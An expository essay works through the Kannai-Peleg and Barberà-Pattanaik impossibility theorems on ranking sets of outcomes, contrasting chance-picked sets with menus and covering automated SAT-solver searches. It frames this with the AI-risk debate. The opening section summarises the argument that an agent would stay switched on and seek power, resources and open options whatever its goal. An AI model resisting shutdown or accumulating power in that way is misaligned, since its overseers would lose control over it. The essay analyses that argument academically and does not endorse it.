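# Can an AI agent consistently prefer larger sets of options? The Kannai-Peleg theorem and the formal theory of keeping options open

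## Sets of outcomes and who picks from them

Much of the worry about advanced AI rests on the claim that an agent does well to keep many futures reachable, whatever its final goal. A switched-off robot cannot fetch coffee or make paperclips, so a robot with either goal has a reason to stay on. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the argument its best-known form. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, includes keeping one's options open among the goals that people in this tradition think useful for almost any further goal, along with staying alive and gathering resources and information. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of the claim for a class of formal environments, where most ways of assigning rewards make it optimal to keep a range of options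 available.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to this claim because something can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. Money would serve many of Thorstad's aims, but Thorstad would not rob a bank to get it, because those aims also include fairness and other people's welfare.

That dispute is about what agents will do. A prior question, from economics and logic, is what it would mean to prefer one set of futures to another, and whether an agent can have such preferences over all sets without contradicting itself. Contradiction is a real worry because Kannai and Peleg (1984), in *A note on the extension of an order on a set*, proved that with six or more outcomes no ranking of all the sets can meet two conditions that both look harmless. "Set of futures" has more than one meaning, and whether the theorem applies to an agent that likes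 to keep its options open depends on which one is used.

### Outcomes, sets and rankings

An *outcome* is one complete way things may turn out. Take a delivery robot whose day can end in three ways: it delivers every parcel, some of them, or none. Call these outcomes 3, 2 and 1, so that a higher number is better for the agent. Three outcomes give seven non-empty sets:

{1}, {2}, {3}, {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3}, {1, 2, 3}.

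In general *n* outcomes give 2ⁿ − 1 of them, so six outcomes already make 63 sets and ten make 1,023. (Most authors leave out the empty set.)

A *set ranking* is a preference relation over sets of outcomes rather than single outcomes. It specifies which sets are at least as good as which others. If A is at least as good as B but B is not at least as good as A, the agent strictly prefers A. If each is at least as good as the other, the agent is indifferent. If neither is at least as good as the other, the pair is unranked.

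The *domain* of a ranking is the collection of sets it has to compare, which need not include all seven. If a robot is at a fork where one corridor leads to {3} and the other to {1, 2}, it has only one comparison to make, so a domain of those two sets is enough. A ranking is *complete* if it compares every pair of sets in its domain, with ties allowed. It is *transitive* if A is at least as good as C whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C.

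One more condition, the *extension rule*, connects the two levels. It requires sets with one outcome to be ranked in the same order as the outcomes themselves, so {3} is better than {2} and {2} is better than {1}. This condition seems hard to reject, but a respectable ranking violates it.

Completeness is a demanding condition. Kelly's rule, a cautious way to rank sets named after the social choice theorist Jerry Kelly, counts B as at least as good as C only when every outcome in B is at least as good as every outcome in C. (Any set also counts as at least as good as itself.) *Manipulation of social choice correspondences under incomplete information* (2025) defines this order and notes that it is in general far from complete. The seven sets above form 21 pairs, and Kelly's rule ranks 14 of them. It ranks {3} above every other set and {2, 3} above {1, 2}, but it does not rank {2} against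 {1, 3}, because 3 is better than 2 and 1 is worse.

An unranked pair is different from a tie, as the same seven sets show. Kelly's rule puts {2, 3} strictly above {2}, but it does not rank {1, 3} against either of them. If {1, 3} tied with both, transitivity would force {2} and {2, 3} to tie as well. Unranked pairs also appear in the AI debate. Tarsney proves that no notion of power that is useful for nearly any goal can rank every pair of options an agent might face.

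### Three readings of a set

Suppose an agent prefers x to y. How does it rank the set {x, y} against {x} and {y}? Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001) open *Ranking Sets of Objects*, their survey of the field, with this example, and answer that the ranking depends on what the set represents. Only one of its members may occur, picked either by chance or by the agent, or all of them may occur together. These three interpretations together support six different rankings.

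| Ranking, best first | Chance picks one | The agent picks one | Both arrive together |
|---|---|---|---|
| {x}, then {x, y}, then {y} | The agent maximises expected utility | – | x is welcome, y is not |
| {x}, then {x, y} tied with {y} | The agent looks only at the worst case | – | – |
| {x} tied with {x, y}, then {y} | The agent looks only at the best case | The agent cares only about what it ends up with | – |
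| {x, y}, then {x}, then {y} | – | The agent values having a choice, or may change its mind | Both are welcome |
| {x}, then {y}, then {x, y} | – | – | Both are unwelcome |
| {x, y}, then {x} tied with {y} | – | Only freedom of choice counts | – |

When chance picks, {x, y} amounts to a lottery with x and y as prizes. The survey does not specify the odds, but as long as both prizes have some chance of coming up, an expected-utility maximiser ranks the lottery below x for certain and above y for certain. A different ranking requires a rather drastic change in the agent's attitude to risk, to pure pessimism or pure optimism.

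When the agent picks, {x, y} is a *menu*, a set of outcomes from which it will choose one. Adding y to {x} does no harm, because the agent can still choose x, but it does no good if the agent cares only about the outcome it gets. Such an agent ranks menus only by their best member, which economists call indirect utility, so it is indifferent between {x} and {x, y}. Barberà and colleagues mention two possible reasons to strictly prefer the larger menu. The agent may value the freedom to choose, or it may have to commit to a menu now and choose later, when its taste may have reversed or x may no longer be available.

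The ranking in the last row of the table violates the extension rule. Under this ranking, {x} and {y} tie even though x is better than y, because a one-item menu offers no choice, however good the item is.

The reading on which everything in the set arrives together fits committees and college admissions. A college that admits a set of students gets the whole set, and two good students may be better than one. This reading does not fit futures, because an outcome is a *complete* way for things to turn out, so no two outcomes can both happen. A robot cannot end the same day having delivered all its parcels and none of them. In the two remaining readings, either chance or the agent picks one outcome from the set, and a preference for options means something different in each. Adding a worse outcome y to {x} makes an expected-utility maximiser worse off if chance picks, but if the agent picks,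 it loses nothing and may gain.

### What may happen and what the agent can bring about

"A set of futures" can mean the futures that may happen or the futures that the agent can bring about. These two sets of outcomes can have the same members.

Decision trees show whether the agent or chance picks from a set of outcomes. In the trees that Tarsney uses, the agent chooses a branch at a square node, and chance determines the branch at a round node. Suppose outcomes 1, 2 and 3 are worth 0, 0.8 and 1 to the agent. If outcomes 1 and 3 follow a square node, the agent will take outcome 3, so reaching that node is worth 1. If they follow a round node with even odds, reaching that node is worth only 0.5. The agent should therefore prefer the square node to getting outcome 2 for certain, but prefer outcome 2 to the round node. The agent's tastes are the same in both cases, so whether {1, 3} is better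 than {2} depends on whether the agent or chance picks the outcome.

Philosophers have met the same gap between possibility and ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy relates an example that Anthony Kenny gave in 1975, in which a person draws from a pack of cards without seeing the faces. Asked for a card that is either red or black, the person can pick one, but they can neither pick a red card on request nor pick a black one on request. Possibility works differently, because if it is possible that the card will be red or black, then it is possible that it will be red or possible that it will be black. Kenny concluded that ability is not a kind of possibility. That may go too far, as some logicians have since built accounts of ability out of sets of possible situations, but the example does show that an outcome can be possible without the person being able to bring it about.

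Researchers in AI planning need to formalize this distinction because a plan must give the agent actions that work however the environment reacts. In *The Nondeterministic Situation Calculus*, De Giacomo and Lespérance complain that earlier formalisms blurred the agent's choices, which the field calls "angelic", with the environment's "devilish" ones. In their running example, an agent starts at position 0 on a track, and the command to go forward moves it one or two positions, as the environment decides. After one forward command, the agent will be at position 1 or 2, but it can't control which.

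But if this agent has a few more moves and can see where it has landed, it can guarantee whichever of the two positions it prefers. If it wants position 1 and overshoots to 2, it steps back. If it wants position 2 and lands on 1, it moves forward again, and if that takes it to 3, it steps back. The set {position 1, position 2}, which was up to chance over one move, is a menu over several. So who picks can depend on how long the agent stays in control and how much it can observe, and a claim that an agent "has many futures open to it" is hard to assess without those details.

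### Tied elections and the ranking of sets

How preferences over sets relate to preferences over their members is an old question. Brandt and Brill, in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Strategyproofness of Irresolute Social Choice Functions*, trace it back at least to Bruno de Finetti in 1937 and Leonard Savage in 1954, who wrote about probability and decisions under uncertainty. Kannai and Peleg came to it from the theory of voting, where it arises whenever an election can end in a tie. Suppose two voters each prefer a different one of two candidates. As Brandt and Brill observe, a rule that must name one winner from these ballots alone has to favour a candidate or a voter. A fair rule declares a tie, so its result is a set containing both candidates.

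A 1970s theorem due to Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite concerns voting rules that always name a single winner. Under every such rule, apart from trivial ones such as dictatorship, a voter can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. To determine whether the same holds for rules that allow ties, we need to know how voters rank sets of candidates, because a lie that replaces one tie with another helps the voter only if they prefer the new tie.

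As far as Kannai and Peleg knew, the decision theorist Peter Fishburn was the first to treat voters' preferences over sets explicitly. In a 1972 paper, Fishburn modeled a tie as an even-chance lottery among the tied candidates. In *Manipulation of social choice functions*, Gärdenfors (1976) gave a principle for comparing sets without knowing the odds.

How much of a voter's ranking of ties follows from their ranking of candidates depends on what they know about the tie-break. Brandt and Brill consider three candidates, who correspond to outcomes 3, 2 and 1 above. If somebody else will pick the winner by a method the voter knows nothing about, the voter can still safely prefer {3} to {1, 2}. To prefer {2, 3} to {1, 2, 3}, the voter needs to know more, for example that the tie-break is a lottery with fixed odds in which every tied candidate has some chance. Gärdenfors's idea that whatever two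 sets have in common may be ignored can justify preferring {2, 3} to {1, 3}, since it leaves 2 against 1. Even then, the ranking of {2} against {1, 3} is undetermined, because it depends on the voter's attitude to risk.

In all of these cases, the voter does not pick the final outcome from the set. *Ranking Sets of Objects*, lecture notes by Endriss (2011), describes this as the usual interpretation for voting, but allows that an optimistic voter might rank ties as if they could choose the winner themselves. Some voting theorists interpret sets differently. *Strategy-Proof Set-Valued Choice on Single-Dipped Domains*, by Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Khare (2026), studies votes on where to put a landfill or a prison. In its model, the vote selects the whole set, for instance a stretch of land, so there is no tie to break.

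Kannai and Peleg kept the voters' reading when they studied the ranking of sets as a problem in its own right. They imagine a tie-breaking device, possibly a random one, that selects one member from each set. "A is at least as good as B" means that the decision-maker would rather have the device select from A than from B, whichever reasonable device is used. The conditions in their theorem are meant to be plausible for someone who has to accept whatever the device selects.

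## Why no ranking of all sets satisfies dominance and independence

Suppose the delivery robot now carries five parcels, so its day can end in six ways, from outcome 1 (no parcels delivered) to outcome 6 (all five). When it chooses a route, it knows which outcomes are possible on each one and which of any two outcomes is better, but it has no idea of the odds. Decision theorists call this situation *complete uncertainty*. *Ranking Specific Sets of Objects* (Maly and Woltran, 2017) mentions self-driving cars as a realistic case, since other road users behave unpredictably and a car cannot measure their plans. An agent might also be in this situation because calculating the odds would take too long to be worth doing.

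This robot compares routes by their sets of possible outcomes, and chance then picks one outcome from the chosen route's set. Below, A ≻ B means the agent strictly prefers A to B, A ≽ B means A is at least as good as B, and A ~ B means they tie. A ∪ {x} is the set A with outcome x added.

### Dominance

*Dominance* has two halves:

- Upper half: if x is better than every outcome in A, then A ∪ {x} ≻ A.
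- Lower half: if x is worse than every outcome in A, then A ≻ A ∪ {x}.

So {2, 3, 5} is better than {2, 3}, and {2, 3} is better than {1, 2, 3}. Neither half of the condition applies when the new outcome ranks between existing ones, as when we add 3 to {2, 5}. Kannai and Peleg call the condition Gärdenfors's principle because Gärdenfors had used a version of it.

*Simple dominance* is the special case in which A has only one outcome. If x is better than y, it requires {x} ≻ {x, y} ≻ {y}, which is how an expected-utility maximiser ranks these sets when chance picks the outcome. Full dominance assumes slightly more. If adding outcome 5 to {2, 3} also made outcome 2 far more likely than outcome 3, the larger set could be the worse gamble. But if the new outcome does not change the relative odds of the old ones, the new gamble mixes the old gamble with something better than anything in it, so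 it is better. A robot that knows nothing about the odds has no particular reason to expect the relative odds to change.

### Independence

*Independence* requires that adding the same outcome to two sets not reverse a strict preference between them. If A ≻ B and x is in neither set, then A ∪ {x} ≽ B ∪ {x}. The preference may weaken to a tie, but the two sets may not become unranked, even if the ranking is incomplete. *Strict independence* also rules out ties, requiring A ∪ {x} ≻ B ∪ {x}.

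Suppose the robot prefers the northern route to the southern one, then learns that a flat battery could end the day with no deliveries on either. The case for independence is that the added outcome is the same for both routes, so it seems to give the robot no reason to reverse its preference. The case for the strict version is that whatever made the northern route better is still there. This argument is weaker, because a robot that looks only at the worst case prefers {3} to {2} but is indifferent between {1, 3} and {1, 2}. Such pessimism may be unwise, but it is coherent, and plain independence allows it.

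Expected utility theory has a different axiom that is also called independence. It applies when the agent mixes each of two lotteries with a third lottery in the same proportion, but adding an outcome to two sets need not keep the proportions equal. Suppose the robot treats all the outcomes in a set as equally likely and values outcome 1 at 1, outcome 2 at 2 and so on. It prefers {4}, worth 4, to {2, 5}, worth 3.5. If we add outcome 1 to both sets, it prefers {1, 2, 5}, worth about 2.67, to {1, 4}, worth 2.5. The preference reverses because outcome 1 has a chance of one half in the smaller set and only one third in the larger.

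A robot that believes it knows the odds can have a good reason to violate independence. In *Preference Orders on Families of Sets*, Maly, Truszczyński and Woltran (2019) acknowledge some tension between the motives for the two axioms, since dominance fits the average quality of a set and independence fits its total. They think both axioms are natural when every outcome may affect a set's quality but nobody can tell by how much, as under complete uncertainty. In *Ranking Sets of Objects: The Complexity of Avoiding Impossibility Results*, Maly (2022) adds the example of a voter facing a tie that an unknown chairman will break.

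### A contradiction with three outcomes

Shortly after Kannai and Peleg published their theorem, Barberà and Pattanaik published a companion result with a much shorter proof in *Extending an order on a set to the power set* (1984). If there are at least three outcomes, no ranking of all the sets satisfies both simple dominance and strict independence.

1. Outcome 2 is better than outcome 1, so {1, 2} ≻ {1} (upper half of simple dominance).
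2. Add outcome 3 to both sets. By strict independence, {1, 2, 3} ≻ {1, 3}.
3. Outcome 2 is worse than outcome 3, so {3} ≻ {2, 3} (lower half of simple dominance).
4. Add outcome 1 to both sets. By strict independence, {1, 3} ≻ {1, 2, 3}.

Steps 2 and 4 contradict each other, because together they rank {1, 3} both above and below {1, 2, 3}. Adding outcome 2 improves {1} but worsens {3}, and strict independence requires both effects when outcome 2 is added to {1, 3}.

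Besides dominance and independence, the proof assumes only that an agent cannot strictly prefer A to B and B to A at the same time, which is part of what "strictly prefer" means. It does not require the ranking to be complete, or to be transitive, since it never combines two preferences to derive a third. An agent therefore cannot avoid the contradiction by leaving some pairs of sets unranked or by having cyclic preferences. Adding outcomes doesn't help, because the argument works for any three of them. With only two outcomes there is no conflict, because {2} ≻ {1, 2} ≻ {1} satisfies simple dominance and there is no third outcome for independence to add.

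Strict independence was already the less plausible axiom, so it is natural to replace it with plain independence. The same four steps then give {1, 2, 3} ≽ {1, 3} and {1, 3} ≽ {1, 2, 3}, so the two sets tie. This is consistent, but the tie is one case of a more general result.

### Every set ties with its best and worst members

Kannai and Peleg's lemma is that if a transitive ranking satisfies dominance and independence, every set ties with the set containing only its best and worst outcomes. This is trivial for sets of one or two outcomes, but larger sets, such as {1, 2, 3, 4}, need a proof.

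If we add outcome 2 to {1}, and then outcome 3, each new outcome is better than everything already in the set, so each addition is an improvement by the upper half of dominance. By transitivity, {1, 2, 3} ≻ {1}. If we then add outcome 4 to both sets, independence gives {1, 2, 3, 4} ≽ {1, 4}.

Adding outcome 3 to {4}, and then outcome 2, makes the set worse each time, because each new outcome is worse than everything already there. Applying the lower half of dominance twice therefore gives {4} ≻ {2, 3, 4}. If outcome 1 is added to both sides, independence gives {1, 4} ≽ {1, 2, 3, 4}. Together with the previous result, this means that {1, 4} and {1, 2, 3, 4} are tied. A larger set only needs more steps of the same kind.

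For the robot this means that {1, 6}, {1, 2, 6} and {1, 5, 6} all tie. If a route could end with no parcels delivered or with all five, it makes no difference whether the other possible result is one parcel or four. This seems to ignore a lot of information, but there is some support for choosing this way when probabilities are unknown. According to Barberà and colleagues, Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz derived the same implication in a more traditional model of such decisions. Barberà and colleagues also prove that simple dominance is enough for the lemma, so an agent can't avoid the ties by restricting dominance to the smallest sets.

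### The Kannai-Peleg theorem

The Kannai-Peleg theorem states that if there are at least six outcomes, no complete and transitive ranking of all the sets satisfies dominance and independence. The proof assumes that such a ranking exists and considers how it compares {4} with {2, 5}. In the robot's case, {4} means that three parcels are delivered for certain, and {2, 5} is a gamble that ends with either one parcel or four. The ranking must put one of these sets higher or rank them equally, and each case leads to a contradiction.

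Suppose first that the robot prefers the sure thing:

- {4} ≻ {2, 5}, by assumption.
- {1, 4} ≽ {1, 2, 5}, by independence, adding outcome 1.
- {1, 2, 5} ~ {1, 5} ~ {1, 4, 5}, by the lemma.
- So {1, 4} ≽ {1, 4, 5}. This breaks the upper half of dominance, because outcome 5 is better than both 1 and 4 and adding it should have been an improvement.

So the robot cannot prefer {4}. The ranking is complete, so {2, 5} must be at least as good:

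- {2, 5} ≽ {4}, by completeness.
- {4} ≻ {3, 4} (lower half) and {3, 4} ≻ {3} (upper half), so {2, 5} ≻ {3} by transitivity.
- {2, 5, 6} ≽ {3, 6}, by independence, adding outcome 6.
- {2, 5, 6} ~ {2, 6} ~ {2, 3, 6}, by the lemma.
- So {2, 3, 6} ≽ {3, 6}. This breaks the lower half of dominance, because outcome 2 is worse than both 3 and 6 and adding it should have done harm.

That completes the proof. Kannai and Peleg fill in all the intermediate outcomes before they reach the contradiction, but one is enough. Both cases use the lemma, which depends on both halves of dominance. But the proof needs only part of independence, because the outcome it adds is always above everything in the two sets or below everything in them.

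The proof uses completeness only once, to infer that the robot must consider {2, 5} at least as good as {4} because it does not prefer {4}. Without that step there is no contradiction, and Kannai and Peleg note that an incomplete ranking can satisfy both axioms. They also show that the result still holds when some outcomes are tied, as long as there are six outcomes with each strictly better than the one before.

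### Totals and averages

Peter Fishburn pointed out to Kannai and Peleg that each of their axioms excludes a familiar way of ranking sets. Dominance rules out ranking sets by the sum of their outcomes' values, and independence rules out ranking them by the average.

Ranking sets by the total value of their outcomes violates dominance, even with only three outcomes. By the upper half of dominance, adding outcome 2 to {1} must raise the total, so outcome 2 must have a positive value. By the lower half, adding it to {3} must reduce the total, so its value must also be negative, which is impossible. Ranking by totals does satisfy strict independence, because adding the same value to two sums leaves the difference between them unchanged.

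Ranking sets by their average value satisfies dominance but conflicts with the lemma once there are four outcomes. For {1, 2, 4} and {1, 3, 4} to both tie with {1, 4}, as the lemma requires, outcomes 2 and 3 must each have a value exactly halfway between those of outcomes 1 and 4. This is impossible because outcome 3 is better than outcome 2.

Kannai and Peleg's theorem also covers rankings that neither add nor average. It therefore goes beyond the explanation that Fishburn's remark might suggest on its own, that the two axioms simply belong to different ways of thinking about sets and should not have been mixed. One such ranking compares sets by their best outcome and uses the worst outcome to break ties. It satisfies dominance, but Maly shows how it fails independence. It puts {1, 3} above {2} because 3 is better than 2. Adding outcome 4 to both sets makes their best outcomes the same,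 so the ranking compares their worst outcomes and puts {2, 4} above {1, 3, 4}.

Kannai and Peleg thought the result explained why nobody had found a standard way to extend preferences from outcomes to sets. But they emphasised that many specific problems of this kind have satisfactory solutions.

### Why six outcomes, and when four are enough

The proof uses six outcomes because it needs a pair, {2, 5}, with two outcomes between its members and one more on each side. The first half of the proof shows that if some outcome lies below a pair, the agent cannot prefer a single outcome between the pair's members to the pair itself. The second half shows that if some outcome lies above the pair, the agent cannot prefer the pair to that single outcome. A pair with outcomes both below and above it must therefore tie with every single outcome between its members. So {2, 5} would have to tie with both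 {3} and {4}, which is impossible because {4} ≻ {3}.

With five outcomes, only {2, 4} has room on both sides, and the only outcome between its members is 3. A tie between {2, 4} and {3} does no damage. Bandyopadhyay (1988), in *Extension of an order on a set to the power set*, showed that rankings satisfying both axioms exist for up to five outcomes. Here is one that works:

{5} ≻ {4, 5} ≻ {3, 5} ≻ {2, 5} ≻ {4} ≻ {3, 4} ≻ {3} ~ {2, 4} ~ {1, 5} ≻ {2, 3} ≻ {2} ≻ {1, 4} ≻ {1, 3} ≻ {1, 2} ≻ {1}

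Every larger set ties with the pair of its best and worst outcomes, as the lemma requires.

This ranking is consistent but somewhat peculiar. It puts {2} above {1, 3}, ties {3} with {2, 4}, and puts {4} below {3, 5}. In each comparison the agent chooses between a guaranteed outcome and a gamble between its two neighbours, but the agent's preference changes as we go up the scale. *Neutrality* rules this out because it requires the ranking of two sets to depend only on how their members compare with one another, not on which outcomes they are. All three comparisons must therefore have the same result.

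Barberà and colleagues prove that if we add neutrality to dominance and independence, the contradiction appears with only four outcomes. The reasoning about room on either side gives a quick way to see it:

- {1, 3} has outcome 4 above it, so it cannot be better than {2}.
- {2, 4} has outcome 1 below it, so {3} cannot be better than {2, 4}.
- By neutrality these two comparisons must have the same result, so both are ties.
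- {1, 4} compares with {2} and with {3} in the same pattern, so it ties with both. But {3} ≻ {2}.

With three outcomes, all the axioms are still compatible. The survey gives a ranking that satisfies them: {3} ≻ {2, 3} ≻ {2} ~ {1, 3} ~ {1, 2, 3} ≻ {1, 2} ≻ {1}.

How much the smaller number matters depends on what the agent knows. If the robot knows only the order of the outcomes, it has no basis for comparing {2} with {1, 3} differently from {3} with {2, 4}, so neutrality is hard to reject. If it also knows that the fourth parcel is urgent medicine and the rest are catalogues, it has good reason to treat the two comparisons differently.

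### A computer search for more impossibilities

Kannai and Peleg found their contradiction by hand. Geist and Endriss (2011), in *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory*, instead used a SAT solver, a program that takes a logical formula of true-or-false variables and either finds values that make it true or proves that there are none.

To put the theorem in this form, Geist and Endriss used one variable for each ordered pair of sets, which is true if the first set is at least as good as the second. A similar variable for each ordered pair of outcomes records which outcome is better. For six outcomes, that makes 63² + 6² = 4,005 variables. Each axiom then becomes a long list of short clauses. For transitivity, there is one clause for every choice of sets A, B and C:

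- A ≽ B is false, or B ≽ C is false, or A ≽ C is true.

For independence, there is one for every choice of A, B and an outcome x outside both:

- A ≽ B is false, or B ≽ A is true, or A ∪ {x} ≽ B ∪ {x} is true.

A program wrote out all the clauses, and the solver showed in about five seconds that no assignment satisfies them. Checking every possible complete ranking one by one would have been infeasible, as there are about 1.5 × 10⁹⁷ of them. In the master's thesis behind the paper, *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Choice Theory*, Geist (2010) had first tried a more general kind of theorem prover, without much success.

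A solver can check only a fixed number of outcomes, while the theorem covers six or more. Geist and Endriss extended the solver's result to larger numbers with a general result about the form of the axioms. If a ranking for ten outcomes satisfied dominance and independence, we could delete four outcomes and every set that contains any of them. The axioms would still hold for the remaining sets, because a statement about *all* sets cannot become false when there are fewer sets. This would leave a ranking for six outcomes, which the solver has shown not to exist. The same argument applies to every number above six.

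An axiom such as "there are at least three outcomes" can be true of a large collection and become false after this kind of deletion. Geist and Endriss therefore allow an axiom to assert that some outcome exists only if it also names a set containing that outcome, because the outcome then remains whenever the set does. All 20 axioms they took from the literature meet this condition. They could not find a way to write neutrality in their formal language, so their search could not have produced the four-outcome theorem.

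They then tested every combination of the 20 axioms for up to eight outcomes, about 8.4 million problems in all. At one second each, these would have taken about 100 days, but shortcuts reduced the time to roughly a day. For example, if a few axioms conflict, any longer list that includes them also conflicts. The search found 84 impossibility theorems, counting only those in which every axiom is needed and the number of outcomes is as small as possible. These include the Kannai-Peleg theorem and the Barberà-Pattanaik theorem. Many of the others are variations or direct consequences of known results, so the total overstates the number of separate discoveries.

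One theorem on the list contradicted the published literature. In 2000, Walter Bossert, Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu had claimed that four axioms exactly describe the ranking that compares worst outcomes first and uses the best ones to break ties. The economist Ricardo Arlegi showed in 2003 that this ranking violates one of the four, namely independence. Geist and Endriss went further and showed that *no* transitive ranking satisfies all four once there are four outcomes. Besides independence and simple dominance, the axioms are simple uncertainty aversion, which prefers a middle outcome for certain to a gamble between a better and a worse one, and simple top monotonicity, which prefers the pair with the better top outcome when the bottom one is the same. The proof is short:

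- {3} ≻ {2, 4} by uncertainty aversion, so {1, 3} ≽ {1, 2, 4} by independence, adding outcome 1.
- {1, 2} ≻ {1} by the upper half of simple dominance, so {1, 2, 4} ≽ {1, 4} by independence, adding outcome 4.
- {1, 4} ≻ {1, 3} by top monotonicity, so {1, 2, 4} ≻ {1, 3} by transitivity, which contradicts the first line.

Uncertainty aversion also sharpens the Kannai-Peleg theorem. Combined with dominance and independence, it leads to a contradiction with as few as four outcomes, even if the ranking is incomplete. A consistent preference for uncertainty does the same. A robot that accepts dominance and independence therefore can't settle its hard comparisons by always being cautious or always being bold.

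Every theorem on the list uses some form of independence, except a trivial one that requires the agent to be both averse to uncertainty and attracted to it. Dominance is less central. One of the new theorems doesn't use it and shows that strict independence, uncertainty aversion and a condition on unions of sets contradict one another when there are five outcomes. Geist and Endriss chose all 20 axioms for the case in which chance picks the outcome, but they note that the same method would work with axioms for the case in which the agent picks from the set.

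## Why a preference for options escapes both proofs

Both theorems are about an agent that has to accept whatever outcome it gets. Suppose instead that each route takes the delivery robot to a depot, where it can choose any outcome in the route's set. Each set is now a menu, so an unwanted extra option does the robot no harm. Yet the lower half of dominance requires {3} ≻ {2, 3}, even though the robot could still choose 3 from the larger set.

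The upper half is as plausible as before, because if the menu {2, 3} gains outcome 5, the robot can take outcome 5 and end the day better off.

### Bad options that the agent can decline

For menus, the natural replacement for the lower half is *monotonicity*, which requires a menu to be at least as good as each of its subsets. *Strict monotonicity* requires it to be better than each smaller subset. Both conditions conflict with the lower half. If x is worse than everything in A, the lower half ranks A strictly above A ∪ {x}, but monotonicity requires A ∪ {x} to be at least as good as A.

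Monotonicity assumes that enlarging a menu does not hurt the agent by making the choice harder. *Ranking opportunity sets, indirect utility and indifferences* (Potoms and Lauwers, 2012) states this assumption explicitly.

Erdamar and Sanver (2008), in *Choosers as extension axioms*, show that dominance is closely tied to someone else making the choice. They imagine an outside chooser with consistent tastes unknown to the agent. One set is at least as good as another if every such chooser would pick an outcome from it that the agent likes at least as much as the one they would pick from the other set. They prove that this test yields exactly Gärdenfors's principle for comparing sets, which includes both halves of dominance as special cases.

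Adding outcome 2 to {3, 4} can hurt the agent and cannot help it, so the smaller set is better. A chooser who likes outcome 2 best will now pick it, which is bad for the agent, and every other chooser will pick what they would have picked before. This argument assumes that choosers have consistent tastes. An erratic chooser might pick 3 from {3, 4} but 4 from {2, 3, 4}, and then adding outcome 2 would help. Erdamar and Sanver show that if the agent has to allow for erratic choosers too, only Kelly's cautious rule remains, and it does not rank these two sets.

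Their paper considers only outside choosers, but we can apply the same test when the agent itself is the only possible chooser. It will pick 4 from both {3, 4} and {2, 3, 4}, so the two sets tie. The harm in the lower half came entirely from the possibility that someone else would want the bad outcome.

### Where each proof stops

Without the lower half, the first two of the four steps in the Barberà-Pattanaik proof still work:

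1. {1, 2} ≻ {1}, by the upper half.
2. {1, 2, 3} ≻ {1, 3}, by strict independence, adding outcome 3.
3. {3} ≻ {2, 3} needs the lower half, so the proof stops here.

Step 4 added outcome 1 to both sides of step 3 to get {1, 3} ≻ {1, 2, 3}. Without step 4, nothing contradicts step 2's conclusion that adding outcome 2 improves {1, 3}.

That conclusion generalises. Take any menu A, an outcome x outside it, and some y in A that is worse than x. The upper half gives {x, y} ≻ {y}. Adding the other members of A to both sides, one at a time, gives A ∪ {x} ≻ A by strict independence. An agent that accepts both conditions must therefore value any extra option, except perhaps one worse than everything on the menu.

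The Kannai-Peleg proof fails even earlier, at the lemma that every set ties with the pair of its best and worst outcomes. We can still prove one direction of the lemma. From {1, 2, 3} ≻ {1}, independence gives {1, 2, 3, 4} ≽ {1, 4}, which also follows from monotonicity. The other direction needs {4} ≻ {2, 3, 4}, which comes from applying the lower half of dominance twice. Without that half, we cannot show that {1, 4} is at least as good as {1, 2, 3, 4}.

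Both cases of the main proof then break down:

- If {4} ≻ {2, 5}, independence gives {1, 4} ≽ {1, 2, 5}. To reach a contradiction, the proof needs {1, 2, 5} to be as good as {1, 4, 5}, and only the lost half of the lemma supplied that.
- If {2, 5} ≽ {4}, the next line was {4} ≻ {3, 4}, another application of the lower half. We can get round it, because the extension rule gives {4} ≻ {3} directly, and independence then yields {2, 5, 6} ≽ {3, 6}. But the following line needs {2, 3, 6} to be as good as {2, 5, 6}, and again the lemma is missing.

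The second case ended with {2, 3, 6} ≽ {3, 6}. This is no longer absurd when the sets are menus, because it follows from monotonicity.

A proof that stops does not show that the remaining axioms are consistent, because some other proof might succeed. Geist and Endriss did find contradictions that use only the upper half of dominance. One of them combines it with strict independence, the extension rule and uncertainty aversion, and needs only four outcomes:

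- {3} ≻ {2, 4} by uncertainty aversion, so {1, 3} ≻ {1, 2, 4}, adding outcome 1.
- {1, 2} ≻ {1} by the upper half, so {1, 2, 4} ≻ {1, 4}, adding outcome 4.
- {4} ≻ {3} by the extension rule, so {1, 4} ≻ {1, 3}, adding outcome 1.

These preferences form a cycle, which transitivity rules out. Geist and Endriss did not find this theorem very interesting, because they were considering sets from which chance picks the outcome, and thought it unreasonable to require the upper half without the lower. For menus, requiring only the upper half is natural, but uncertainty aversion makes no sense, because an agent that can pick from {2, 4} can take outcome 4. So this theorem does not rule out a preference for options. To show that no other theorem does, we need rankings that satisfy the remaining axioms.

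### Ranking menus by their best outcome

The simplest candidate is the *best-element ranking*, which compares menus only by their best outcomes. With three outcomes it has three levels:

{3} ~ {1, 3} ~ {2, 3} ~ {1, 2, 3} ≻ {2} ~ {1, 2} ≻ {1}

Ranking sets by their best outcome is complete and transitive because it inherits both properties from the ranking of outcomes. It satisfies the extension rule, and it is monotone because adding an outcome never makes the best one worse. It also satisfies the upper half of dominance, since an outcome better than everything in A becomes the new best. It fails the lower half because adding an outcome worse than everything in A leaves the best outcome unchanged, so the two sets tie.

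Ranking menus by their best outcome also satisfies independence, because adding the same outcome to two menus never reverses the preference between them. Suppose A ≻ B, so A's best outcome is better than B's, and we add x to both menus. If x is worse than A's best outcome, A ∪ {x} is still preferred to B ∪ {x}. If x is better, it is the best outcome in both menus, so they tie.

This tie is why strict independence fails. The robot prefers {2} to {1}, but {2, 3} ties with {1, 3} because it will choose outcome 3 from either. The best-element ranking therefore escapes the Kannai-Peleg theorem by violating only the lower half of dominance, and the Barberà-Pattanaik theorem by violating strict independence as well.

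Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied agents who choose a menu now and an item from it later. Kreps showed that a complete and transitive ranking of menus is the best-element ranking for some ranking of outcomes if and only if it satisfies one condition, which Barberà and colleagues call *extension robustness*: if A ≽ B, then A ~ A ∪ B. This means that adding a menu that is no better than the one you have gains you nothing.

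One direction is immediate. For the other, use the single-outcome menus to rank the outcomes, and take a menu {a, b, c} in which a comes out best:

- {a} ≽ {b}, so {a} ~ {a, b} by extension robustness.
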